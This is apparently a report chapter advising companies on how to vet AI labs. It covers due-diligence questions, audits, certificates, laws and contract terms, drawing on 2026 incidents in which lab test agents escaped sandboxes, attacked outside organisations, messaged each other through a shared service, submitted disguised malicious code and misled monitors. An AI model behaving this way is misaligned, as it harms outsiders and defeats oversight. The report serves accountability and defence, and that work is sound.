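The hosting firm in the example had the least confidence in its estimate of how often a lab's test agents would try to get in. A company can narrow that estimate a little by asking the lab how it runs its tests. A buyer can ask during due diligence, and a host can ask because the lab is its customer. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* advises enterprise buyers to press vendors on controls such as sandboxing, monitoring and escalation, as well as on model behavior. This is good advice because outsiders can check controls more easily than a model's character.

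| Question | Evidence to ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can stop a test, how fast, and what obliges them to? | A written rule with a time limit, and the date when staff last stopped a test | "Our team responds to alerts around the clock" |
| 2. What can a model under test reach, directly or through another system? | A list of permitted destinations, and the result of a recent attempt to get out | "Our tests have no internet access" |
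| 3. What do separate test runs share? | A list of shared services and credentials, marking those a model can write to | "Every run has its own sandbox" |
| 4. Which research runs do you monitor while they happen? | The share of runs covered, by type, and who gets the alerts | "We monitor our models continuously" |
| 5. When did your models go out of bounds in the past year, and how did you search? | A dated list with near misses, and the number of records searched | "We know of no incidents" |
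| 6. Do unreleased models follow the same rules? | Rules that depend on what a model can do, whether or not it is for sale | "The model you are buying passed our safety tests" |
| 7. Who else runs your models with safeguards reduced? | The number of testers and partners, the rules they signed, and checks made before each test | "We work with leading outside experts" |
| 8. How soon would you warn an outsider? | A deadline that covers non-customers, and a named contact | "We notify customers as the law requires" |
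| 9. Can research systems reach customer data? | Separate accounts and credentials, and a test from the research side | "We encrypt your data" |
| 10. What do you check again when a more capable model arrives? | A dated escape test using the new model | "We have validated our sandbox" |

The questions are ordered by how much each answer would have revealed about OpenAI in June 2026. That order is based on one incident, so companies with other concerns may want to change it. A company that sends a lab medical records should start with customer data, and one worried about a repeat of the Irregular cases should start with outside testers.

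Three grades are enough: 0 for a refusal or a general assurance, 1 for a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and 2 for a specific claim with a dated record behind it. An admitted failure can earn a 2 if the lab says when it happened and what changed, because marking down admissions would favour labs that never looked for failures. Adding up the ten grades would be a mistake, because excellent data separation doesn't protect a host from a test that nobody at the lab will stop.

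Labs can reasonably withhold some details, because a map of a research network would help an attacker. But a lab can disclose its time limit for stopping a test without revealing anything dangerous, and it can show more sensitive records on a screen under a confidentiality agreement. Seeing the records does not establish that anyone independent has verified them.

### What OpenAI could have answered in June 2026

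Suppose a customer had sent OpenAI this list of questions on June 30, and someone there had asked every team and searched the logs before answering truthfully.

If asked about stopping tests, OpenAI would have had to say that three days earlier, on-call staff had traced suspicious network activity to a test and let it continue. A buyer would not need technical knowledge to find that worrying.

OpenAI later wrote that the workloads in the incident "did not have direct internet access", so the table's weak answer about internet access would have been true in a narrow sense. But agents had been reaching the internet through the package service since May 26, so a buyer should always ask about indirect routes. A buyer should also distrust a guarantee of containment, because labs can no longer promise that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment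 problem is getting harder* (2026). A lab gives a better answer if it admits this and explains what happens after an escape.

A buyer should ask about anything that two runs can both write to, whatever the lab intended it for. OpenAI could truthfully have said that every run had its own sandbox, but many runs used the same credential for the package service, and agents left each other messages there. The first known file that an agent wrote there dates from April 20. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

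OpenAI had a fairly good monitoring programme. It used AI models to read the written reasoning of agents in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that these monitors did not run on the cyber evaluations that led to the break-in. If a buyer had asked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning, the company would have truthfully said yes. Asking how much of each type of run was monitored would have exposed the gap.

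The list of past incidents should have included the forbidden internet access that an internal team saw in late May. It might not have, depending on who answered, because the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board in July. Anthropic would have given a worse answer, because in June it could have said in good faith that it knew of no break-ins when its records already contained some. This is why the question also covers how the lab searched. METR has documented 44 cases of agents working against what users wanted, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Given that number, a large lab that reports no incidents has probably not looked very hard.

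The other five answers would have revealed less. OpenAI could have said that it was training a research model to be persistent and work with other agents, and that only a few staff used it. Few buyers would have seen a threat to outsiders in that. OpenAI could have named Irregular as a tester without knowing that Irregular's environment was open to the internet. To answer truthfully about warning outsiders, OpenAI would have had to mention the Hugging Face users whose credentials its agents had misused in May.

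Before the July incident, OpenAI would probably have given a reassuring answer about customer data, and the incident supported that answer. Agents took control of a research cluster, but OpenAI found no effect on customer data. Its answer about rechecking the sandbox would also have been reassuring, but wrongly so. OpenAI says it "had tested and validated this sandbox", yet the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A follow-up question about the test the agents were taking might have been more useful, since many of its tasks may have been impossible, and those tasks led agents to look elsewhere.

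### OpenAI's plan as a benchmark

OpenAI's August report contains the most detailed plan a lab has published in response to the 2026 break-ins, so buyers can judge other labs' answers against it. OpenAI now designs its research environment assuming that agents may take over a machine or even a whole cluster. It bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems, but lets them use saved web content when a task requires it. Two independent sets of network controls enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, so a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to escape. Each high-risk run also gets its own virtual machine, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services these runs can still contact.

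OpenAI now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored during all training and tests in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of the more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. The rule depends on capability, so it covers a prototype that OpenAI never intends to sell. It does not cover weaker models, although Anthropic's false police tip came from one of its smaller models.

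OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an important change from June, when staff could let a test continue without ruling out a serious problem.

If both steps work, a dangerous run should stop about an hour after the monitor flags it. That would be much faster than on July 19, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first shutdowns. Agents can still do a lot in an hour, though. On July 11, they averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour.

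Parts of OpenAI's plan were unfinished in August. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI listed tools for halting tests across the company that it was still developing, and it was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. A buyer should ask when each of these went into use. The plan is weakest on notifying outsiders. OpenAI promises to settle who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate" but sets no deadline, so it would still get a low grade on that question. A buyer who wants a deadline would have to get it in a contract.

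### Would the new monitoring have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the July agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

During the investigation, however, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to spot "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident". OpenAI does not say whether its claim about paging staff relies on those improvements. If it does, the test shows that OpenAI can detect a repeat of the July incident, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would detect the next one, which may look different.

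OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate. If one in 1,000 harmless runs paged staff, 20,000 runs would produce 20 false alarms, and staff would have to clear each within 30 minutes. People who face that every day may start dismissing alerts too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem with its training environments, where human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false.

Even an alert "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach might not have been early enough for everyone. The agents first ran their own code in the Modal customer's container at 08:30 on July 9, about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have reached OpenAI too late to prevent the attack on Modal's customer.

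Anthropic's test of its own monitors is a useful comparison because it included a failure, in which Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor about the PyPI attack. Anthropic found that its live blocking system caught such behaviour reliably. This result is also retrospective, but it suggests that buyers should prefer labs that monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning, as OpenAI says it now does.

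### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI also claims that the prompts and software used in its products can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI credits the ChatGPT set-up in one passage of its report and the Codex set-up in another. It may have tested both. A company that uses only one of them should ask which result applies.

The hundredfold reduction is a ratio, and OpenAI does not give the starting rate. If half of all runs in the research set-up attacked outside infrastructure, one run in 200 would still do so after the reduction. If the starting rate was one in 1,000, the remaining rate would be one in 100,000. The word "can" also suggests the best result more than the typical one.

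Even if the figure is right, it describes only the product. The figure is reassuring for a company that uses Codex on its own code, but these protections did not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the July tests without them. The figure should not raise a lab's grade on any question about research.

If clear instructions make a model much less likely to attack outsiders, though, labs could easily include some in their tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. A lab can do this and still measure how well the model hacks the permitted target.

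### How Anthropic, Google and Meta compare

Anthropic's commitments overlap with OpenAI's but rely less on people reacting in time. Anthropic's blocking system for internal tests ends the task automatically, whereas OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown as an end goal. Blocking is better when the system detects the danger, because agents can do a lot in an hour. If the system misses the danger, somebody still has to notice and stop the run, and OpenAI's time limit is the clearer rule for that.

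Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Its rules for outside testers are more specific than OpenAI's and include keeping the model's access keys outside the test environment. OpenAI promised on August 4 to review its own rules for testers "in the coming weeks", so a buyer can now reasonably ask what it decided.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing near misses. It searched records of recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, none of which led to a break-in outside. This is a good answer to a question about past incidents. It also means that Irregular was not the only place with wrong settings.

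Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the AI Control Roadmap, which Google published on June 18, before the July break-in. Under the roadmap, Google treats capable agents as possible insider threats and plans for the possibility that one might try to evade oversight or copy a model out of the company. This is a sensible starting point, and it would have been a strong answer at the time.

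Google's evidence is mostly about agents doing ordinary work. Google analysed one million internal coding tasks, according to eWeek, and Google DeepMind (2026) says related research helped it build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misread a request or were too eager to complete it. Google contrasts this with hostile intent, but the distinction is not very reassuring, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying too hard to finish a task. A buyer should ask Google whether the same controls cover its cyber evaluations and outside testers.

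Meta's customers have a specific reason to ask about outside testers, because Meta's model got out through the same environment at Irregular. Anthropic's rules apply to organisations that test Anthropic's models, so a Meta customer should ask whether Irregular must follow equivalent rules when it tests Meta's, and who at Meta checks that it does. The customer should also ask about rules for stopping tests and warning outsiders. On both, a written rule with a time limit would match or exceed OpenAI's benchmark.

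### What a small buyer can learn from published documents

A company that spends $500 a month on a model is unlikely to reach a lab's security team, but it can still answer some of these questions from what labs publish.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and behaviour, with each model release. Its risk reports, published every three to six months, are more useful here because they cover the company's own use of its models. The August report, for example, describes how Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring and prevention, independent external testing, and loss of control. A reader with limited time could go straight to those sections, or search any such document for "sandbox", "internet access" and "external testing".

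System cards can contain real warnings. Before the September report, Anthropic's cards had described milder forms of the faults behind its break-ins. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. A careful reader could have learned that Claude models sometimes cut corners to finish a task, but not how bad it might get, because Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that. So a buyer should take a worrying finding in a system card seriously and give much less weight to the absence of one.

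Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out what a lab intends to do as its models become more capable, so they can earn a 1 but rarely a 2. Comparing the current version with the previous one is worthwhile because a removed commitment may be more informative than the ones that remain. Incident reports are better evidence of what a lab does. A small buyer with time for only one document should probably read the lab's latest incident report.

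It is also easy to email the first two questions to the lab. If it doesn't answer, the company can record that and give the lab less access.

### When to narrow or refuse a deal

After the first two disclosures in July, Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did make the risk "no longer hypothetical". Several more cases have followed, at more than one lab. A company that refused to deal with any lab that has had an incident would now have few to choose from, and it might pick one that knows of no incidents because it never searched its records. Refusing would also not protect the company from incidents at labs it has no dealings with.

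For most companies, the grades should decide how much access a lab gets. A lab that scores 0 on internet access, monitoring and stopping tests can still supply a chatbot that sees only public text, but it should not hold standing credentials for production systems. If a lab cannot explain how it separates research from customer data, the company should send only data it could survive losing. A host could reasonably decline to store test answers for a lab that will not name an emergency contact.

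It makes sense for a buyer to refuse a product if one of the lab's answers contradicts the lab's published reports, because the buyer then has no reason to believe its other nine answers. It also makes sense to refuse a product that needs deep access to work, such as an agent that changes production code, if the lab will not discuss its controls. A company should also turn down early access to a model with reduced safeguards unless it can isolate and monitor that model as strictly as a testing contractor should. The model would run on the company's own network, so the company would have to answer these questions itself.

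## What audits, certificates and legal disclosures can show

A lab's answers to a buyer's questions are self-reported, and in 2026 some labs would have unknowingly given wrong answers. Buyers therefore want evidence from someone else. Labs are most likely to offer a security certificate, which often doesn't cover the research environment at all.

### What the common certificates test

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls were well designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.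 For example, to check that the provider closes the accounts of staff who leave, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and look up when each lost access. A Type II report is much more useful to a buyer because it lists the tests and any failures.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it assesses its own security risks, reviews a list of 93 controls, and records which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An outside body audits this system, issues a certificate that lasts three years, and returns every year for a shorter check. A buyer normally gets the certificate without the auditor's detailed results.

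ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems and assess how they could affect individuals and society. This comes closest to addressing the risk of test agents harming outsiders, because a lab that took the assessment seriously would consider that risk. But the auditor checks only that the lab has an assessment process and follows it, and nobody has to test whether a model can escape its sandbox.

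Even a SOC 2 audit that included OpenAI's research environment might have missed the problem in June. A Type II audit is good at finding staff who ignore a procedure, but much worse at detecting bad decisions by staff who follow it. A typical control requires staff to investigate security alerts and record what they decide. On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated and let the test continue. If they recorded that decision, they probably complied with the control.

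### How to read a scope statement

A company seeking a certificate largely decides what the auditor examines, so the scope statement matters more than the name of the standard. For example, a hypothetical company, Acme, might have a certificate for "the information security management system supporting the development and operation of the Acme API and Acme Chat Enterprise". "Development" might include the clusters where Acme trains and tests its models, or only the software that delivers them to customers. Since the statement names two products and no research systems, a buyer should assume the narrower meaning until Acme confirms the wider one in writing.

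A SOC 2 report has a longer system description, which the buyer can search for "training", "evaluation" and "research". The report also names suppliers, such as a cloud host, that the service depends on but whose controls the auditor did not test. A testing contractor like Irregular would probably not be named among them, because customers can use Claude or ChatGPT whether or not Irregular is working. The report may therefore neither cover the contractor nor list it as excluded.

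The buyer should also check the dates. A report covering the year to March is not evidence about a cluster the lab built in May. Labs may cover the gap with a "bridge letter", but the lab's own management writes it and no auditor checks it. If the auditor's opinion is "qualified", at least one criterion was not met, and the buyer should read those details first.

The labs have mostly described their certificates by product. OpenAI has presented its SOC 2 Type II report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, and Google lists its SOC and ISO coverage by Google Cloud product. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Unless that certificate lapsed early, Anthropic held it during all four of its break-ins, which shows how little an outsider could learn from the certificate. The break-ins don't mean that the certifier did a bad job, since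 they began in Irregular's environment.

None of these descriptions shows that an auditor examined the systems where the lab tests its models. Scopes can change at each renewal, so a buyer should ask for the current one and assume it excludes research systems unless they are listed. A lab that confirms the exclusion still helps the buyer, who then knows to look for other evidence.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

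METR and Redwood investigated the July break-in by directly examining what happened in a research environment. Their investigation is an example of AI assurance, the independent checking of an AI developer's claims about its models, safety and security. Its terms are useful to know because other labs may offer buyers something similar.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but after METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, OpenAI had added a larger set from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

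A lab that chooses which records an outsider sees may leave out relevant ones. The team tested for this by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, and buyers should look for something similar in any assessment, but it is incomplete. OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and the team could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems.

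The team could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigation was therefore preliminary by the standard METR itself had just set out. According to The Decoder, METR said a thorough investigation would require, among other things, running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour and searching the training data, which could take weeks or months.

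OpenAI set the period for METR's review. METR gives the official dates as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records it read were from July 7 or later. The warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 fell outside the agreed period. The team also agreed not to assess what an infrastructure partner would most want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how OpenAI had investigated it, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

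OpenAI published its own report on the same incident, partly informed by the team's work. The team did not see that report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. This investigation therefore provides no evidence for OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring and the hundredfold reduction in attacks, although a reader could easily assume that each report confirms the other.

### Money, redactions and future invitations

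METR took no fee, but it used OpenAI's models for free and estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. Credits for analysing transcripts are much less of a temptation than the same amount in cash. The team still depended on OpenAI, because many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and OpenAI had to raise the usage limits for the team to finish in time.

The team used those credits mainly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

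OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR had secured the right to describe the terms of the work in general, and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, so readers know that something is missing but can't judge how much it matters.

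METR also discloses in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with labs, and that it was "consciously aware" that the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It notes that OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and supplied more data when asked. It also sees some value in not punishing a company for sharing information voluntarily.

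These reasons seem fair, but a stronger reason to believe the findings is that many of them embarrass OpenAI, and one contradicts OpenAI's explanation of the agents' goals. METR would probably not have published those if it had been writing to please its host. The footnote is still a good reason not to read much into the report's tone, since a problem METR describes mildly may have been more serious than it sounds.

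### The Frontier Risk Report and tests of monitoring

An investigation of one incident doesn't show a buyer how agents behave at other labs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a broader study, the Frontier Risk Report, which METR had published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether each lab's monitoring would stop them.

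METR's main conclusion was that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

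METR's conclusion looks fairly accurate in hindsight. OpenAI had launched the July agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, but hundreds of them were working on a project that nobody had authorised, and they did not hide it very well. The reassuring half of the conclusion depended on an active investigation, and OpenAI was not conducting one for much of that period. A buyer who read the report in May would have needed to ask each lab who was looking for this kind of activity.

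METR also tested monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models, which need to reason in writing to do hard tasks, would find it very difficult to get past the monitors. That inference is reasonable, although Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors about the PyPI attack.

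In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI, which one person from METR and one from Redwood worked on for three weeks. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the two testers found several new vulnerabilities. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

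A buyer can use that estimate, which outsiders made after looking for themselves, to judge how much a lab monitors. It doesn't show whether traffic eligible for monitoring reaches a monitor that works, or whether alerts reach someone who will act on them.

The Frontier Risk Report is less helpful for comparing labs. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, explains that each lab received a private report, while the public one summarises findings across all four. A large customer could reasonably ask a lab to share its private report, or at least the part on monitoring. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments from August to October 2026, which the customer could also ask about.

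### More access for assessors, less for readers

Some labs now give outsiders more access than METR had in July. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks to add Hugging Face, a victim of another lab's tests, as an assessor. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

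Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition because it takes no payment. Operational independence is harder to achieve, since an assessor can do very little if the lab withdraws its access.

Deeper access for assessors has not necessarily given the public more to read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had a much weaker formal position when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report,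 and Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an assessor's independence, because an assessor who sees few secrets gives the lab little to remove.

Public disagreement between the assessor and the lab is a better sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it disagrees about whether those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds, which METR considers plausible. The two documents show that METR will contradict a lab that gives it access. Neither is about sandboxes, so a buyer learns nothing about containment from them.

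An assessor with deep access to a lab is also a fourth party to the lab's customers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It also did a first scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. A buyer should ask a lab whether its evaluators can see customer data and, if so, which rules they follow.

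### Grades of assurance

An "independent assessment" could be a two-week test of a chatbot or an audit with years of access to a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|
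| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, with a few internal documents | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Several systems, samples of test logs, past incidents and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Anything of concern, with full access to every model | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and decision-making, with checks for active deception | Not yet |

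They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. A partner worried about research environments gains most from the move from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 concentrates on one system, usually the product. At AAL-2 the auditor also reads records of how staff escalated problems and made decisions, and interviews them about how this works in practice. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI in early July would almost certainly have missed the decision of June 27, but an AAL-2 audit could have found it if the sample of records happened to include it.

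Brundage and colleagues also explain how a sound audit can mislead through an "abstraction error", in which the auditor is right about the part examined but the reader draws the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a lab's flagship product may be well controlled while its internal research models, or preview versions for partners, carry more risk. A lab may also have a secure public product but poorly protected training systems. Product certificates can mislead in the same way. Brundage and colleagues published this in January 2026, the month of Anthropic's first known break-in.

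The scheme's lower levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception, as Brundage and colleagues accept, and its higher levels do not exist yet. The paper's many co-authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess labs, and these groups would have more work if labs adopted the scheme. Buyers should know this, but it is no reason to reject the argument.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs do not yet make structured, standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify. Cotra was one of the METR researchers at OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. These gaps are a serious problem for an audit of whether a model is safe, but less so for an infrastructure partner, whose questions are mostly narrower.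 For example, OpenAI has said that staff should pause a severe alert they can't clear within 30 minutes, and an auditor with the logs could check today whether they do.

### What labs must disclose by law

The laws on frontier AI require labs to disclose some information about their internal work, but most of the useful detail goes to governments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. California exempts these summaries and incident reports from public records requests.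 From 2027 the office is to publish a yearly overview that doesn't name the developers.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model files, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have had to report it under the deception clause, but its lawyers could have argued that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. A partner could not look up what OpenAI decided.

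The published frameworks may be more useful to buyers than the incident reports. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Buyers therefore have more reason to rely on a specific promise about containment in a framework than on the same promise in a sales presentation, though a vague promise is useless in either.

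New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law closely. Developers above California's revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This deadline is shorter than California's, so the government will get information sooner, but only once the lab has noticed the incident.

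Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so a company renewing a contract in 2027 can't rely on one. A buyer should read an audit's scope as carefully as that of a SOC 2 report, because an auditor who only checks whether a lab followed its own framework will find few problems if the framework requires little.

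The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a way to comply. Under the code, labs have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 days for serious harm to property. Labs that sign also send the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, and publish summaries of these where needed to manage the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

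The AI Act largely exempts research and testing a company does before putting a model on the market. A lab could argue that this covers a prototype it never meant to release, like the one that did most of the damage in July. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product. Until a regulator settles the point, partners can't be sure that the European rules cover research.

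### Whether a lab must tell the organisation it harmed

Incident reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all go to public authorities. None of these rules requires a lab to tell the company whose systems its model entered. OpenAI and Anthropic did contact victims, but that doesn't mean another lab would have to.

Data protection law deals better with leaks from a lab than with break-ins by a lab's model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a lab that processes personal data for a business customer must tell that customer without undue delay if the data leaks. Many US states have similar rules. These duties generally fall on whoever was holding the data when the breach occurred. If a lab's model breaks into another organization's systems and takes personal data, that organization may therefore have to notify its own users, possibly before it knows whose model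 broke in.

An infrastructure partner can try to get a right to notice in its contract, but a bystander has no contract to put it in.

### Matching the evidence to the question

A buyer with limited time should begin with the question it most needs answered and ask for the evidence that could answer it.

| Evidence | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Did controls on the named systems work during the audit period? | Could a model under test reach outsiders, if research is out of scope? |
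| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Does the lab manage security risks systematically within the stated scope? | Which controls failed, and what happens at a testing contractor? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does the lab have a process for assessing what its AI could do to people? | Would the sandbox hold? |
| METR and Redwood's July investigation | How did the agents behave, and what were they trying to do? | Do OpenAI's fixes work? |
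| Frontier Risk Report | What could internal agents at four labs do in early 2026? | Which lab is the safest supplier now? |
| Outside tests of monitoring | How much agent activity can the lab monitor, and can someone get around it? | Will staff stop a test after an alert? |
| AAL-2 audit, where a lab has had one | How do staff handle alerts and past incidents in practice? | Is the lab deliberately hiding something? |
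| Safety framework published under state law | What has the lab promised, in terms a regulator could enforce? | Has the lab kept the promise? |
| Incident report to a government | What does the lab tell the authorities about its most serious failures? | Has a lab's model been in the partner's own systems? |

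## Contract terms that cover a lab's research

A company that does business with a lab can ask for a contract that promises warning and compensation if the lab's models harm it, when the law doesn't already require the lab to warn it. The labs' standard business terms offer little of either, because they cover the product and the customer's data and barely mention research.

### What the standard terms promise

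OpenAI dates its current Services Agreement January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The May 2025 version and a version that the US government approved for its own buyers in April 2026 have the same main liability terms, so the current version very likely has them too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar structure. Both labs cap liability, and both sides of each contract give indemnities, which are promises to cover specified losses or legal claims that another party faces.

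| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Indemnities |
| Lost profits | Excluded, unless the lab was grossly negligent, acted wilfully, or broke its security or confidentiality duties | Excluded |
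| Lab's indemnity | Claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property | The same, for paid use |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its content, its applications or its misuse of the service | Claims related to its inputs or its misuse of the service |
| What triggers a notice | A breach that exposes the customer's personal data | The same |
| Deadline for notice | "Without undue delay" | 48 hours |

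The notice terms are in separate data protection documents, from OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (*Data Processing Addendum*, 2025). Both documents cover only personal data, so neither would require the lab to report a leak of a customer's source code if the files contained no personal data.

The liability cap and the exclusion of certain losses are separate limits on a claim. If OpenAI breaks its security duties, a customer can claim lost profits as well as direct costs, but the total still can't exceed one year's payments. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data even if it breaks its security duties, and their limits also apply to negligence claims.

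Google sells its models to businesses mainly through Google Cloud, whose standard terms have long followed the same pattern: they cap liability at 12 months' fees, exclude lost profits, and provide an indemnity for intellectual property claims. However, Google has defined a data incident more broadly, to cover incidents involving any customer data on systems it controls.

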